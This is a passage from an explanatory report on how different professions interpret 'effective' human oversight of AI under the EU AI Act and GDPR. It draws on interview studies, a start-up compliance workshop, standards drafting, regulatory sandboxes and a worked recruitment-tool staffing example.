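The difference can affect whether a system is reviewed again. Suppose a targeting system passes a legal review during development, and a later software update leads operators to accept its suggestions more quickly. An engineer who treats the lifecycle as a fixed list of stages might record the review as complete. A lawyer who treats it as a continuing process would want to review the system again, because operators now use it differently. But the lawyer's approach can be hard to act on if nobody says when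 the next review is due. Dorsey and colleagues accept that engineering lifecycles already include governance, and they want to keep both meanings.

They propose documentation that begins in the planning stage and continues into use. It would record intended uses, assumptions, tests, performance limits and human reviews, so that people can connect early decisions with later results. They want operators to take part in planning and developers to help investigate incidents, and they want the first question to be whether anyone should use the system at all. They also warn that a list of stages could become a mere checklist if there is no real oversight.

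This is a report by four people about their own collaboration, so it doesn't show how common the misunderstanding is. But they come from several disciplines and discovered the difference while working together. They named it and suggested records that both sides could use. The repertory grid study's separate interviews couldn't have shown this kind of exchange.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

States haven't agreed on binding limits, but a supplier can try to set them by contract. The AI company Anthropic asked the US government for assurances that its Claude models would not be used for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).

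The two sides disagree about whether the developer or the military should set the limits. Anthropic wanted to rule out certain uses in advance, even if a commander later judged them appropriate. The government argued that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. A developer may see that ability as a way to keep a system safe, while a military customer may see it as giving a private company control over a weapon. Both sides could say that they were defending human control.

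The courts have ruled on the designation but not on how much human judgment a weapon needs. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation two to one, with the majority accepting the government's security argument. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), reports that the appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

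## What happens when these professions meet inside one organisation?

A lawyer and an engineer with the same employer have to settle their disagreements in meetings, forms and task lists, rather than in court as Anthropic and the Pentagon could. They usually do this while the company is trying to release a product. Outsiders rarely see the process, so most of the evidence comes from interviews, many of which focus on AI ethics or fairness and cover oversight only briefly. Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos had closer access than most researchers for *Engaged AI Governance* (2026), because Jarvers was the AI governance officer of the company they studied.

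### Ninety minutes at a start-up

The company makes AI software that trains and supports industrial workers. It has about ten people in development and related roles and is certified under the AI management standard ISO/IEC 42001. None of its products is high-risk under the AI Act, but its leaders wanted to prepare in case that changed.

The certificate confirms that an organisation has processes for governing AI, but the Act sets requirements for each system. Developers at a certified company may therefore have little idea what their product has to log or explain. Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos call this the "last mile" problem, after the final stretch of a delivery.

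They used insider action research, in which someone tries to solve a problem at their own workplace and studies the attempt. Jarvers extracted 14 requirements from the Act and grouped them under six themes, one of which was human oversight and monitoring. The list was adapted to the company in two meetings with the chief technology officer (CTO). Papakyriakopoulos, who had no ties to the company, reviewed the work every week.

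In November 2025, three AI engineers, four other developers and a product owner met for a workshop. It lasted 90 minutes, the most that the company's leaders were willing to pay for, and Jarvers fitted it into a strategy session that was already scheduled. Three groups took two themes each, wrote down what the team already did and proposed further steps. Everyone then placed the proposals on a chart of impact against effort, discussing each one until they agreed. An outside co-facilitator took independent notes. Afterwards the researchers refined the proposals, agreed a 12-month plan with the CTO and entered the tasks as tickets in the developers' task-tracking software.

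### Useful, already done, or paperwork

The team welcomed some requirements because it already wanted the result. The Act requires logs, and the engineers wanted a way to trace errors that customers reported. Two developers met both needs by installing Langfuse, an open-source tool that records what an AI system does at each step. The job took about 32 hours of work over two days. When they ran into trouble on the first day, the CTO allowed only one more because a customer deadline was close.

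Other requirements seemed to need almost no work. People must know when they are dealing with an AI, and a two-hour audit found that the chatbot's name, icon and opening message already made this clear. The team thought human oversight also needed little work, because the product took no actions on its own, users could review its output, and access controls limited who could do what. One developer described the aim as a "feeling of co-creation". The team still had to document this design with screenshots and workflow diagrams, and to create warnings about automation bias.

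Formal risk management fell in the low-impact, high-effort corner of the chart, labelled "Money Pit". The developers looked for risks every day as they tested and debugged, and they saw the formal process as something for auditors. For the technical documentation, Jarvers interviewed three developers and drew diagrams of the software's architecture with them. This took about eight hours, and they judged the benefit beyond compliance to be "negligible".

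Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos explain these ratings by who benefits from each requirement. Requirements that help users or developers scored high on impact, and those that mainly help auditors and regulators scored low. Their explanation is plausible, but unclear rules may account for part of the pattern. The European Commission had still not published the simplified documentation template promised to small companies in the Act. The team also built on other companies' models and wasn't sure what the rules on training data required of it.

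### Had the team really met the oversight requirement?

Developers know what their product does, but they can't tell from its design whether users catch its mistakes. A group of two or three people had about 20 minutes to assess current practice on oversight and one other theme. The study then followed three actions in detail for eight weeks, none of them on oversight. Nobody tested the review screen on users. The team planned one new measure, a warning about automation bias, and Laux and Ruschemeier consider that kind of measure insufficient on its own.

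The ratings could make this worse. The team saw oversight as useful and thought it took few resources, while formal risk management took many and was nearly useless. But testing a control, for instance with planted errors, is a risk officer's job. A team that followed its own ratings would document its review screen without finding out whether it worked.

The log also records only which customer organisation used the system, not which person. For certain high-risk systems, the Act requires logs to identify the people who verified the results. To record individual users, the developers would have to change how the product handles logins and logging, which might create a privacy problem. With a log that identifies only the organisation, the hypothetical employer's lawyer couldn't show that any particular recruiter had reviewed a rejection.

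One workshop participant complained that the requirements "could mean everything and nothing". No lawyer attended the workshop, although Jarvers had consulted legal scholars in earlier work on the requirements. The study therefore shows how developers and a product owner responded to one governance officer's translation of the law, but not how four professions would negotiate over it.

After the workshop, seven of the eight participants agreed that governance requirements compete with product quality for limited time and resources. Some were also more positive about governance than before, and one now saw it as "less like a necessary evil". The survey asked for names, and Jarvers had a professional stake in the workshop's success, so the positive responses deserve some caution. The complaint about resources is more convincing because politeness would have discouraged it. The evidence is still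 limited to eight people at one company that had chosen to prepare early.

People with no particular product to consider were much less sure what oversight meant. For *Solutions & Challenges of AI Practitioners in AI Act Compliance*, Lawo, Neifer and colleagues (2025) interviewed seven men in Germany in July and August 2024, as the AI Act was coming into force. Their jobs included product manager, lead AI engineer and head of digitalisation, and none was a lawyer or risk officer. One, a "technology evangelist" at a very large IT company, pointed out that the Act doesn't specify what qualifications an overseer needs. He wondered whether oversight was a round-the-clock job or one for "someone who looks at a report on Mondays". He would have preferred an AI that monitors other AI. The head of digitalisation wanted "control gates", where a person checks the system at critical points.

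An engineer would build three quite different systems from these answers. The start-up's developers may have been more confident because they already had a review screen, and a vague requirement is easier to regard as met when the product already has a similar feature. They also had less at stake, since their product wasn't high-risk. Lawo and colleagues recorded predictions made before anyone had much experience of the Act, so their interviews don't show what the seven companies went on to build.

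Their interviews do suggest why a lawyer might be missing from such a workshop. The same evangelist said law firms specialising in AI had long waiting lists, and that his company didn't have the budget. Another interviewee had a flowchart for checking whether the Act affected a process. A product manager worried that two companies, each making its own assessment, could reach different conclusions from the same facts.

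### The people in between

Somebody has to turn an article of law into a task that a developer can finish. At the start-up, the governance officer did this, and before the workshop the work existed mostly in the officer's head and in documents that colleagues seldom read.

In *Investigating Practices and Opportunities for Cross-functional Collaboration around AI Fairness in Industry*, Deng, Yildirim and colleagues (2023) call this "bridging work". They held 17 interviews and five workshops with 23 practitioners from 17 companies. The participants included data scientists, designers, product managers and engineers, but again no lawyers or risk officers. All had worked on fairness with people in other roles, so the study shows how such work happens but not how common it is.

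Much of the bridging between professions consisted of making abstract terms concrete. A data scientist and some user researchers wrote a glossary that explained fairness measures using situations from their company's healthcare services. A product manager turned regular team meetings into joint evaluations, because engineers tended to look at the model's output and product staff at the customers' experience. One machine-learning engineer, tired of answering the same questions, used their spare time to write a crash course for colleagues. The company later gave it to all new employees.

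Managers often overlooked this work, and most organisations didn't count it in annual reviews. It isn't clearly part of anyone's job, and when it succeeds, the main visible result is a colleague asking a better question. Some people also expected it to be over quickly. When a designer scheduled another fairness workshop, a data scientist asked whether they hadn't already answered that question in an earlier one. Treating oversight as a task to finish once would be risky, because a vendor can update its tool and the recruiters who understood its weaknesses can leave.

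The translator may also have no power to insist on anything. Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, interviewed 25 people, most of them current or former ethics staff at technology companies. Four worked in machine learning without an ethics role. They also spent about 40 hours at public events such as talks and conferences, so the researchers heard about conflicts inside companies without observing them directly.

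Product teams were usually friendly to the ethics staff, but product managers controlled the time and the money, and launch dates came first. According to one former ethics worker, no vice-president wanted to defend the team if it got in the way of a launch. Engineers who received a fairness tool asked whether they had to reach 80% or 85%, and there was often no clear answer. Frequent reorganisations broke up the personal relationships that ethics staff relied on, and one intern's team had three bosses in three months. People who raised concerns felt they were risking their careers. One left his job because he expected that he would some day have to blow the whistle without protection.

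The start-up's governance officer was better placed, because the CTO had approved the workshop and made its results part of the company's plan. Even so, the customer's deadline limited how long the developers could spend on the log. The officer also kept final responsibility for compliance, so the workshop did more to spread knowledge of the requirements than to share the burden of meeting them.

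Other departments may be happy with that arrangement. For *Trust and Transparency in AI*, McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 professionals in Ireland and the UK, recruited through their own networks. Ten described isolated departments or gaps in communication. Some said their departments didn't want to be responsible for AI compliance and thought another department should make sure they complied. Technical staff stressed weaknesses in the system, while people in jobs such as marketing operations saw accountability as a matter for suppliers or the compliance department. Eight worried that AI systems had too few humans in the loop. Two wanted companies to have a mandatory oversight role, which could resemble the data protection officer that the GDPR requires in some organisations. Such a title would make the translator visible but wouldn't by itself give them the authority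 to stop a launch.

Some companies have made legal review a regular step in development. *"Simplifying" European AI Regulation* (Hacker, Kilian and Costas, 2025) draws on 15 interviews and a workshop with 15 stakeholders, all held in September and October 2025. A small legal technology company said it now had to go through an extra round of compliance and legal review, which takes time. Empion, an HR company, said it had started early on risk analyses and on validating its systems. These interviewees spoke for their employers in a study about simplifying the AI Act, so they had reasons to emphasise the burden or their own readiness.

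The timing of the loop also matters. The ethics staff whom Ali and colleagues interviewed had better experiences when teams consulted them while designing a product. But teams often came to them after training a model and shortly before launch, when changes were hard to make. A lawyer who first hears about the recruitment tool's routing rule after the engineer has finished it faces the same difficulty.

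### Somebody else's module

Programmers divide software into modules so that each person can work on one part without knowing the details of the others. Widder and Nafus (2022), in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, found that people tend to divide responsibility the same way. They interviewed 27 people who build AI, all but one of them men, from eight companies, three universities and six open-source projects. The participants generally accepted that AI could do harm but thought preventing it was somebody else's job.

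Who participants thought was responsible depended on where they stood in the supply chain. One participant, far from any final use, compared the work to making machines that make pipe, which a customer then turns into gun barrels. An engineer who built demonstrations of machine translation expected the next engineer to know about bias and the client to bear final responsibility. Closer to the users, a technical lead who made virtual-reality software for defence clients was glad that programme managers dealt with the customers.

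Ethics checklists had low status. Some teams passed them to contractors, and one woman felt pigeonholed into pre-release administrative work that nobody else wanted. A user experience researcher said that filling in the ethics assessment wasn't his role, though he talked to customers and might have answered it better than an engineer.

One team in Widder and Nafus's account disliked a client's request for software to track the movements of garment workers, and gave the project low priority until the client went away. But the team resisted quietly, and nothing in the account suggests that the company learned a general lesson from it.

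The recruitment tool has a supply chain too, from the developer of the language model through the vendor to the employer. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why the last organisation in such a chain may not know about a risk. A supplier may keep the information confidential, or may not know that it has created a risk. Or the risk may appear only when parts from several suppliers work together.

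That last problem can also arise between departments. *No One to Blame* (2026) describes how responsibility shared among several roles, teams or levels of management can become so diluted that no single person has to answer for a bad outcome. In the recruitment project, the engineer's routing rule, the number of recruiters and the threshold for rejection may each look reasonable, but together they produce thousands of rejections that nobody has read.

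### Tickets, checklists and diagrams

People who translate between professions leave documents behind, and some of these are much more useful than others.

| Artefact | What the translator used it for | How colleagues responded |
|---|---|---|
| Log | To meet a legal duty and trace errors at the start-up | Engineers used it to answer customers' complaints |
| Ticket | To put governance tasks into the start-up's ordinary work | Developers installed the log within two days |
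| Checklist | To add fairness questions to another company's privacy assessment | Every product team had to answer them before a launch |
| Diagram | To document how the start-up's software fits together | Developers saw almost no value in it beyond compliance |
| Formal risk records | To connect the start-up's risk management with development | Developers expected much effort and little benefit |

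The log comes closest to a boundary object because the engineers and the governance officer both needed it for their own work. Only the officer needed the diagram, which recorded what the developers already knew.

The checklist succeeded for another reason: the data scientist who wrote it worked with their team to add its questions to a ten-question privacy assessment that product teams already had to complete. Deng and colleagues call this "piggybacking". The data scientist had tried several times to introduce a separate fairness checklist, but the company had refused. After the questions were added, people from other teams got in touch because they wanted to work on fairness too, but the data scientist doubted that the arrangement could last without more support from the company's leaders.

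A company could add oversight questions to a privacy assessment in the same way. But people filling in the form might focus on the GDPR's question of whether a person takes part in each decision, and pay less attention to whether that person can spot a faulty score.

Writing work as tickets also favours tasks with a clear end, because a developer has to be able to close each ticket. A developer can finish "Add screenshots of the review screen" in an afternoon, but "Make sure that recruiters notice errors" has no obvious end. It would probably need a fixed test, such as a monthly batch of planted errors, to work as a ticket.

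### Four documents and 2,500 unread rejections

In the recruitment project, the tool must, under the engineer's ticket, send the least certain 15% of applications to a recruiter, and it passes that test. The product team designed a careful screen for those 1,500 applications. The risk register lists the recruiters' review as a control, along with a monthly sample of 300 applications that nobody has read. According to the lawyer's file, a recruiter takes part in every rejection.

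The last statement is false, because at least 2,500 of the 8,500 unread applications were rejected. Only someone who compares the file with the ticket will notice this. The lawyer therefore has to return to the question of solely automated decisions.

The risk officer can find errors by sampling, but sampling doesn't settle that question, because Article 22 of the GDPR protects each applicant individually. Even if the officer drew all 300 applications in the sample from the 2,500 unread rejections and found no errors, no human would have reviewed the other 2,200.

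The recruiters can't read all 4,000 provisional rejections in full in their 360 hours a month. One possible compromise is to use the engineer's rule to decide how long a recruiter spends on each rejection instead of whether a recruiter sees it.

The 1,000 least certain rejections go into a long queue, where a recruiter spends two minutes on a first judgement and ten on a full reading. The other 3,000 go into a short queue, where a recruiter has four minutes to compare the application with the job's main requirements and record a view before seeing the score. If the recruiter thinks the applicant may be suitable, the application gets a full reading. No rejection email goes out until a recruiter has confirmed the decision.

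The four minutes are an assumption, as is the estimate that recruiters will move one in ten applications out of the short queue.

| Task | Applications | Minutes each | Hours a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long queue | 1,000 | 12 | 200 |
| Short queue | 3,000 | 4 | 200 |
| Full reading of cases moved from the short queue | 300 | 10 | 50 |
| Risk officer's sample of rejections from the short queue | 300 | 10 | 50 |
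| Planted errors, 50 in each queue | 100 | 8 on average | 13 |
| Total | | | 513 |

The employer is 153 hours short. Covering them would take roughly one more full-time recruiter, with nothing to spare for sick leave. Spending ten minutes reading every rejection, with the same checks, would take about 730 hours and require more than two extra recruiters. If management hires no one and keeps everything else in the table the same, the short queue gets less than a minute per application.

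Everyone gives something up. The engineer's tool can no longer reject anyone by itself. The lawyer accepts a short reading for most rejections, although no court has ruled that four minutes is enough. The risk officer samples rejections that a recruiter has already confirmed, so learns less about the tool's overall accuracy. Recruiters stop reading uncertain applications that the tool would accept, so more weak candidates will reach interviews. That trade-off seems reasonable, since an interviewer can correct a mistaken acceptance, whereas a rejected applicant has usually lost the job.

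The planted errors show whether recruiters can review properly in the shorter time. Suppose they catch 35 of the 50 errors in the long queue but only 15 of the 50 in the short one. Four minutes would be too little, and raising it to six would take another 100 hours a month. The professions should agree beforehand on what gap they will tolerate, because once the result is in, the employer will have a strong reason to call it acceptable.

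The compromise also leaves out applications that pass the threshold but rank too low for anyone to open. A cautious lawyer would treat these as rejections too. Reading them at four minutes each would add about 67 hours per 1,000 applications.

Finding the conflict takes less time than acting on it. At the start-up, the workshop took 12 hours of the participants' time in total, and the first three actions took 42. If the employer's lawyer, engineer, risk officer, product designer, head of recruitment and compliance manager met for 90 minutes, the meeting would take nine hours of staff time. The compliance manager should bring the ticket, the screen design, the risk register and the lawyer's file, and afterwards make sure that all four describe the same procedure. If the engineer changes only the ticket, the register will still list a sample of unread applications, and the next auditor will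 test a control that no longer exists.

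## How do standards, sandboxes and company practice settle the meaning?

The hypothetical employer's lawyer, engineer, risk officer and product team can agree that a recruiter needs only four minutes for most rejections, but their agreement doesn't bind a regulator or a court. Others will help decide what "effective" oversight means. A committee is writing a standard, national authorities will test systems with companies, and judges may eventually look at what most employers already do.

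### A standard that counts as compliance

The AI Act leaves much of the technical detail to harmonised standards, which European standards organisations write at the Commission's request. If the Commission approves a finished standard, it cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal. Anyone who then follows the standard gets a "presumption of conformity", as the Commission explained to the European Ombudsman in February 2026. This means that authorities treat the system as meeting the legal requirement the standard covers. A vendor may use another method, but then has to show that the method satisfies the Act.

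The committee's choice of words can therefore matter more in practice than the statute's. Standards use "shall" for a requirement and "should" for a recommendation. A vendor that only prints a warning in the manual can't claim the presumption if a clause says vendors "shall" test for automation bias, but it probably can if the clause says "should". For most vendors, that wording could settle whether a warning is enough long before a court rules on Article 14.

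The standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, is still a draft. JTC 21, a joint committee of the private standards organisations CEN and CENELEC, is developing it. Germany's standards body, DIN, published the draft on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October, according to its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). Luxembourg's Portail Qualité lists it as under development. Following the standard gives no presumption of conformity until the committee finishes it and the Commission cites it.

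The whole standards programme is late. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025) announced an "exceptional and temporary measure" to speed it up. The EU also postponed the high-risk duties, partly so that companies would have standards before the duties applied (Danish Standards, *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*). The first harmonised standard for the Act, on quality management, was published in the Official Journal only in October 2026 (Ingenieros.es, *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*, 2026). Meanwhile, Spain's AI regulator, AESIA (2025), has issued its own guideline on human oversight and plans to update it as the standards develop.

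DIN lists the draft's headings, which show how many of the Act's open questions the committee has taken on. The second column is inferred from those headings.

| Heading in the draft | What the clause could decide |
|---|---|
| Reaction timeframe | How quickly a person must be able to act |
| Overload and conflict | Whether a vendor must consider how many cases each recruiter gets |
| Testing for automation bias | Whether a warning in the manual is enough |
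| Disregard, override, reverse, safe state transition | Whether one button can serve for several of these |
| Limitations on residual risk | How much risk a vendor can leave for the employer to manage |

Oversight measures fall under three further headings: retrospective review, alert-triggered intervention and continuous monitoring. None of these appears to mean approving each output before it takes effect, although a separate part on remote biometric identification covers blocking unreviewed results. A vendor might therefore meet the standard by reviewing rejections after the emails have gone out, even though the rejections would still be solely automated under the GDPR.

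The standard also won't cover much of what employers must do. BSI's *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework* describes its main audience as organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. The Commission's request to the committee covers Article 14, which sets out the provider's duty, but not Article 26, which sets out the deployer's. One of the Commission's criteria for reviewing standards is that requirements should concern a product's design and properties, not an operator's competence or resources.

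That criterion suits a stop button, but not a resource such as the recruiters' 360 hours. A vendor could fully conform even if its customers' recruiters have no time to use the screen. Another criterion calls for reproducible tests, although Langer and colleagues had already warned that traditional compliance testing can't easily assess effective oversight.

### Who sits on the committee

Critics say that industry engineers outnumber fundamental rights specialists on JTC 21. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory found that 54 of the committee's 143 members represented companies and 24 represented consultancies, together 55%, according to Euronews (2025). Civil society had about 13 members (9%), while Microsoft, IBM, Google and Amazon together had at least 13. The group concluded in *Bias baked in* (2025) that corporations were writing the rules for their own products.

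The Commission instead cites a questionnaire that the committee's own inclusiveness group launched in March 2025, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. Both counts could be accurate, since a self-employed consultant might appear as a consultancy in the first and as an independent in the second. Outsiders can't check, because the committee's online platform shows only which national standards body appointed each expert, and the Commission holds no official statistics.

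The figures support the complaint that industry has more seats than civil society. They don't fully support the claim about engineers and rights specialists, because neither count records people's professions. A technology company may send a lawyer, or a consumer group may send an engineer.

Taking part in standards work doesn't guarantee influence, either. In slides that CEN and CENELEC (2026) published from a January seminar, the European Trade Union Confederation described its right to give an opinion as "nice to have" but with "limited teeth". Votes go through 34 national standards bodies, and the confederation doesn't have enough experts to send one to each. Lewis, Lasek-Markey and colleagues (2025) add in *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* that large multinationals can afford teams of standards experts, while charities, small firms and academics struggle to keep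 contributing. But an organisation for small businesses leads the working group on risk and quality management, and a European consumer organisation has experts in every working group.

The Commission defends industry's role by arguing that the work is highly technical and that companies are the main users of standards. This is a good defence for setting the format of a log, but a weaker one for oversight, where someone has to decide how many faulty rejections a reviewer may miss. Knowing how to build the tool doesn't qualify anyone to decide that. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which interviewed standards experts and civil society organisations, concluded that neither the Act nor its standards were likely to answer such legal and political questions.

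In November 2026 the European Ombudsman closed an inquiry into the process. In *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Ombudsman found no maladministration and accepted that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before approving them, but encouraged it to press the standards bodies for more transparency.

The Commission's review does have some force. The Commission rejected ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard that many companies already use, as a way to meet the Act's quality management requirement. It cited "foundational differences" over the meaning of "risk" and the purpose of the management system.

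### Testing a system together with the authority

A regulatory sandbox is a supervised setting in which a company develops or tests a new product with guidance from the regulator. Financial regulators have used sandboxes since 2016. The AI Act requires every member state to have at least one for AI, according to Landa-Oregi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2026), in *Designing a Boundary Negotiating Artifact for Collaborative Socio-Technical Sense-Making*.

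*Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* (Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a small company with a recruitment tool. The company turns the legal requirements into design choices, tests and evidence. The authority comments and the company revises until they reach a provisional understanding of what counts as enough oversight. They then write an exit report together, which other authorities and companies may be able to use.

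Our invented vendor might enter the sandbox with an override button and a training manual. The authority could ask how many faulty scores recruiters catch, and the vendor could run a trial with 50 planted errors. Suppose recruiters catch 30. The Act doesn't specify whether 60% is effective, so the two sides would have to argue about it, and the exit report would record the figure and the reasons for accepting or rejecting it. The next vendor would start from that report rather than from the word "effective" alone.

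Sandboxes have weaknesses that could undermine this. Landa-Oregi and colleagues report that authorities in some countries have little or no technical expertise in assessing AI, so a vendor may easily impress them with the wrong test. National authorities also have wide discretion. The European Parliament has warned that providers may deliberately choose less strict sandboxes. If they do, the most lenient reading of "effective" could attract the most companies.

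### Why some uncertainty may be useful

Deckenbrunnen and colleagues argue that regulators need some legal uncertainty, within reasonable bounds, in order to learn, though companies usually treat it as a burden. Nobody can remove all of it in advance, because AI develops faster than anyone can write specifications. Where a rule is open to interpretation, lawyers, engineers and regulators have to work out together what it means for a particular system. Authorities and standards bodies can collect evidence from these attempts and pass it to the Commission, which can use it to improve the rules.

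If a committee settles the details too early, that process stops. Companies do only what the specification lists, the specification becomes outdated, and somebody has to write another one to cover what it missed. Powerful participants also gain more from an early settlement if they dominate the committee that writes it.

Deckenbrunnen and colleagues want legal certainty in the long run, and warn that lawmakers shouldn't use their argument as an excuse to leave requirements deliberately unclear. They favour a common core of requirements, with room to adapt measures and thresholds to each use. For recruitment, the core might require every vendor to measure what share of planted errors reviewers catch, while the acceptable share would depend on what happens to people when a reviewer misses one.

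The negotiation needs something to work on. A boundary object, such as the label on a museum specimen, already has a structure that everybody accepts. The information scientist Charlotte Lee proposed the term "boundary negotiating artifact" in 2007 for the documents, models and processes that people use when no such structure exists yet. One group uses the artifact to explain its view to another, and the two change it as they go. Deckenbrunnen and colleagues give several examples:

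- Teams from different disciplines used wikis, tables, charts, literature reviews and summary reports to propose ideas and keep a shared understanding of complex work.
- Engineers use prototypes to negotiate requirements and compare alternatives before they settle a design.
- The exit report from a sandbox carries one case's interpretation to people who weren't there.
- The Sandbox Configurator, a proposed software framework, has a specification language in which different groups enter the legal requirements, the aims of the tests and the modules for a particular field. Dashboards then show each group the parts it needs.

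The last example comes closest to a working tool for oversight. A lawyer could enter "a recruiter must be able to reverse a rejection", and an engineer could attach the test for it. Because the software keeps earlier versions, everyone can see who changed what. Deckenbrunnen and colleagues suggest that a meaning has stabilised once new versions hardly change. But versions would also stop changing if one side gave up or stopped coming to meetings, so the record needs to list who was still taking part.

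Their case is theoretical. They draw on published work and analyse two technical frameworks as illustrations, but did not observe a sandbox. They say that nobody has yet established how well these concepts apply to regulation. Landa-Oregi and colleagues, several of whom also wrote the first paper, later designed a tool with a catalogue of tests, a shared dashboard and a report generator. They leave its qualitative evaluation to future work, so it is still unknown whether such a tool helps a lawyer and an engineer understand each other.

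### What companies lose while they wait

A vendor with a release date can't easily wait for the meaning of human oversight to settle. The law firm Cuatrecasas reports in *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI* that businesses were concerned about the original August 2026 deadline because they lacked standards and guidelines. Landa-Oregi and colleagues, who offer AI assessments to companies, find that most developers struggle to choose a test, run it and interpret the result. Surveys that Deckenbrunnen and colleagues cite link the uncertainty to hesitant investment and uneven preparation.

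The burden falls more heavily on small companies. A large company can hire lawyers to argue for its reading, and may have an employee on the standards committee. A small one may spend money on a review screen and find out in 2028 that the authority expected something else.

Applicants lose as well, since a vendor that doesn't know what "effective" means may choose the defensible interpretation that is cheapest to implement. Sandboxes offer some protection because an authority can object. But the Act lets most vendors of recruitment tools assess their own systems without an outside assessor, and Deckenbrunnen and colleagues accept that what a company learns this way mostly stays within the company.

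The case for useful uncertainty therefore depends on where people negotiate what a rule means. An open rule may well lead to a better one in a sandbox, where the regulator understands the tests and others can read the report, but in a vendor's own compliance meeting it mainly gives discretion to the people who have to pay for the result. The companies' demand for certainty is also reasonable, though a bad standard would provide it as surely as a good one.

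### Two rehearsals of the Act

Policy prototyping is a way to find out earlier whether people can apply a rule. Participants try to comply with the legal text and report where they get stuck. Deckenbrunnen and colleagues summarise two such exercises on human oversight.

| | Open Loop (2022) | Ooms and colleagues (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | More than 50 companies | Companies, civil society and technical experts |
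| Method | Joint work on the requirements through an online forum | Workshops in four phases, from mapping use cases and technical properties to drafting and checking compliance documents |
| Findings on oversight | The requirement was one of several with problems of clarity and feasibility | Vague wording caused problems, but its flexibility let several groups shape the result |

Open Loop, a programme that Meta supports, reported on the exercise in *Artificial Intelligence Act: A Policy Prototyping Experiment*. The participants tested an earlier text of the Act, two years before it became law. They and Meta had an interest in lighter or clearer duties. The participants' difficulties may still have been real, and one recommendation, more collaboration in sandboxes, isn't obviously self-serving.

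The workshops that Ooms and colleagues describe in *From Policy to Practice* are better evidence on oversight, because they focused on that requirement and included people with no product to sell. Their participants also took a more balanced view of vague wording, which gives Deckenbrunnen and colleagues some support from outside their own theory. Participants may have valued the flexibility more because they weren't risking a product, a fine or a missed customer deadline in the workshop.

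Neither exercise, as Deckenbrunnen and colleagues describe it, had overseers use the resulting arrangement while somebody counted the errors they missed.

### When judges defer to procedures

Courts will have the last word on "effective", but they may take their idea of it from companies. The American sociologist Lauren Edelman developed this theory, called legal endogeneity, from employment discrimination law and set it out in *Working Law* (2016). "Endogenous" here means that the law's content comes partly from the organisations it regulates. The process runs roughly as follows:

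1. Legislators pass a broad rule, such as a ban on discrimination, without saying exactly what employers must do.
2. Personnel managers, lawyers and consultants tell employers how to comply, and recommend policies, training and complaints procedures.
3. Employers copy these from one another until any respectable organisation has them.
4. Inside the organisation, managers reinterpret the legal aim as a management aim. A discrimination complaint becomes a personality clash or a case of poor communication.
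5. Judges come to see the procedures as signs of fair treatment, and may accept them without asking whether they work.

This outcome is usually called symbolic compliance, in which procedures and documents show compliance without changing what the organisation does. A procedure such as a complaints office can still help people, but Edelman was concerned that courts stop checking whether it does.

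Complaints procedures are the classic case. In a 1999 article, Edelman, Christopher Uggen and Howard Erlanger found that personnel professionals were promoting these procedures as protection against lawsuits before courts had given much reason to think they would work that way. Courts later accepted this view. In 1998 the US Supreme Court held that employers could defend themselves against some harassment claims by showing that they had taken reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment, and that the employee had unreasonably failed to use the procedures available.

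*When Organizations Rule* (Edelman and colleagues, 2011) analysed 1,024 federal court opinions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999. Judges deferred to employers' structures more often over time, and were more likely to defer when the person suing had little power. This is substantial evidence about American judges, but it covers only the minority of disputes that end in an opinion.

The theory fits human oversight uncomfortably well. "Effective" is a broad standard, consultants already sell advice on it, and companies can easily copy an organisational chart, a training certificate and an override button. A court that sees all three could assume that recruiters really review applications.

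The EU has gone further than the system Edelman studied by building deference into the law itself, whereas American judges gradually came to defer to employers' procedures. Under the EU's presumption of conformity, a system that meets a standard is presumed to comply with the law, and companies help to write that standard. But the EU also has checks that American employers' procedures never faced. The Commission reviews each standard, and the European Parliament or a member state can formally object to it.

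European judges don't always defer, either. In the Uber drivers' case, the Amsterdam appeal court looked beyond the staff's formal role in the deactivations. This is one dispute under data protection law, but it suggests that a judge who asks about the actual review, rather than the policy, can stop the process at its last step.

### What happened to privacy

Privacy law went through a similar translation before AI oversight did, and researchers disagree about the result. The American legal scholar Ari Ezra Waldman interviewed technologists and lawyers for *Designing Without Privacy* (2018). He found that many engineers reduced privacy to something they already knew how to build, such as encryption, while lawyers concentrated on privacy notices. Both groups could miss questions such as whether a product should collect the data at all. In *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020), Waldman linked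 this to Edelman's theory and argued that paper trails, audits and training were taking the place of real protection.

Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan had reached a more hopeful conclusion. For *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground* (2011), they interviewed chief privacy officers at American companies. The law was patchy, and the Federal Trade Commission enforced a very broad ban on "unfair or deceptive" practices. Unsure what the regulator would object to next, the officers went beyond the minimum and pressed their companies to ask what customers would expect and to consider privacy while designing products. A later book, *Privacy on the Ground* (2015), compared five countries and found the most ambitious practices in the United States and Germany, whose privacy laws differ greatly.

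The accounts disagree partly because the researchers interviewed different people. Bamberger and Mulligan chose officers whom their peers regarded as leaders, and such leaders are likely to describe their programmes at their best. Waldman spoke to less senior people. One company could supply both accounts if an officer has an ambitious policy and an engineer does no more than encrypt a database. Waldman presented the interviews as a parallel story, not a refutation.

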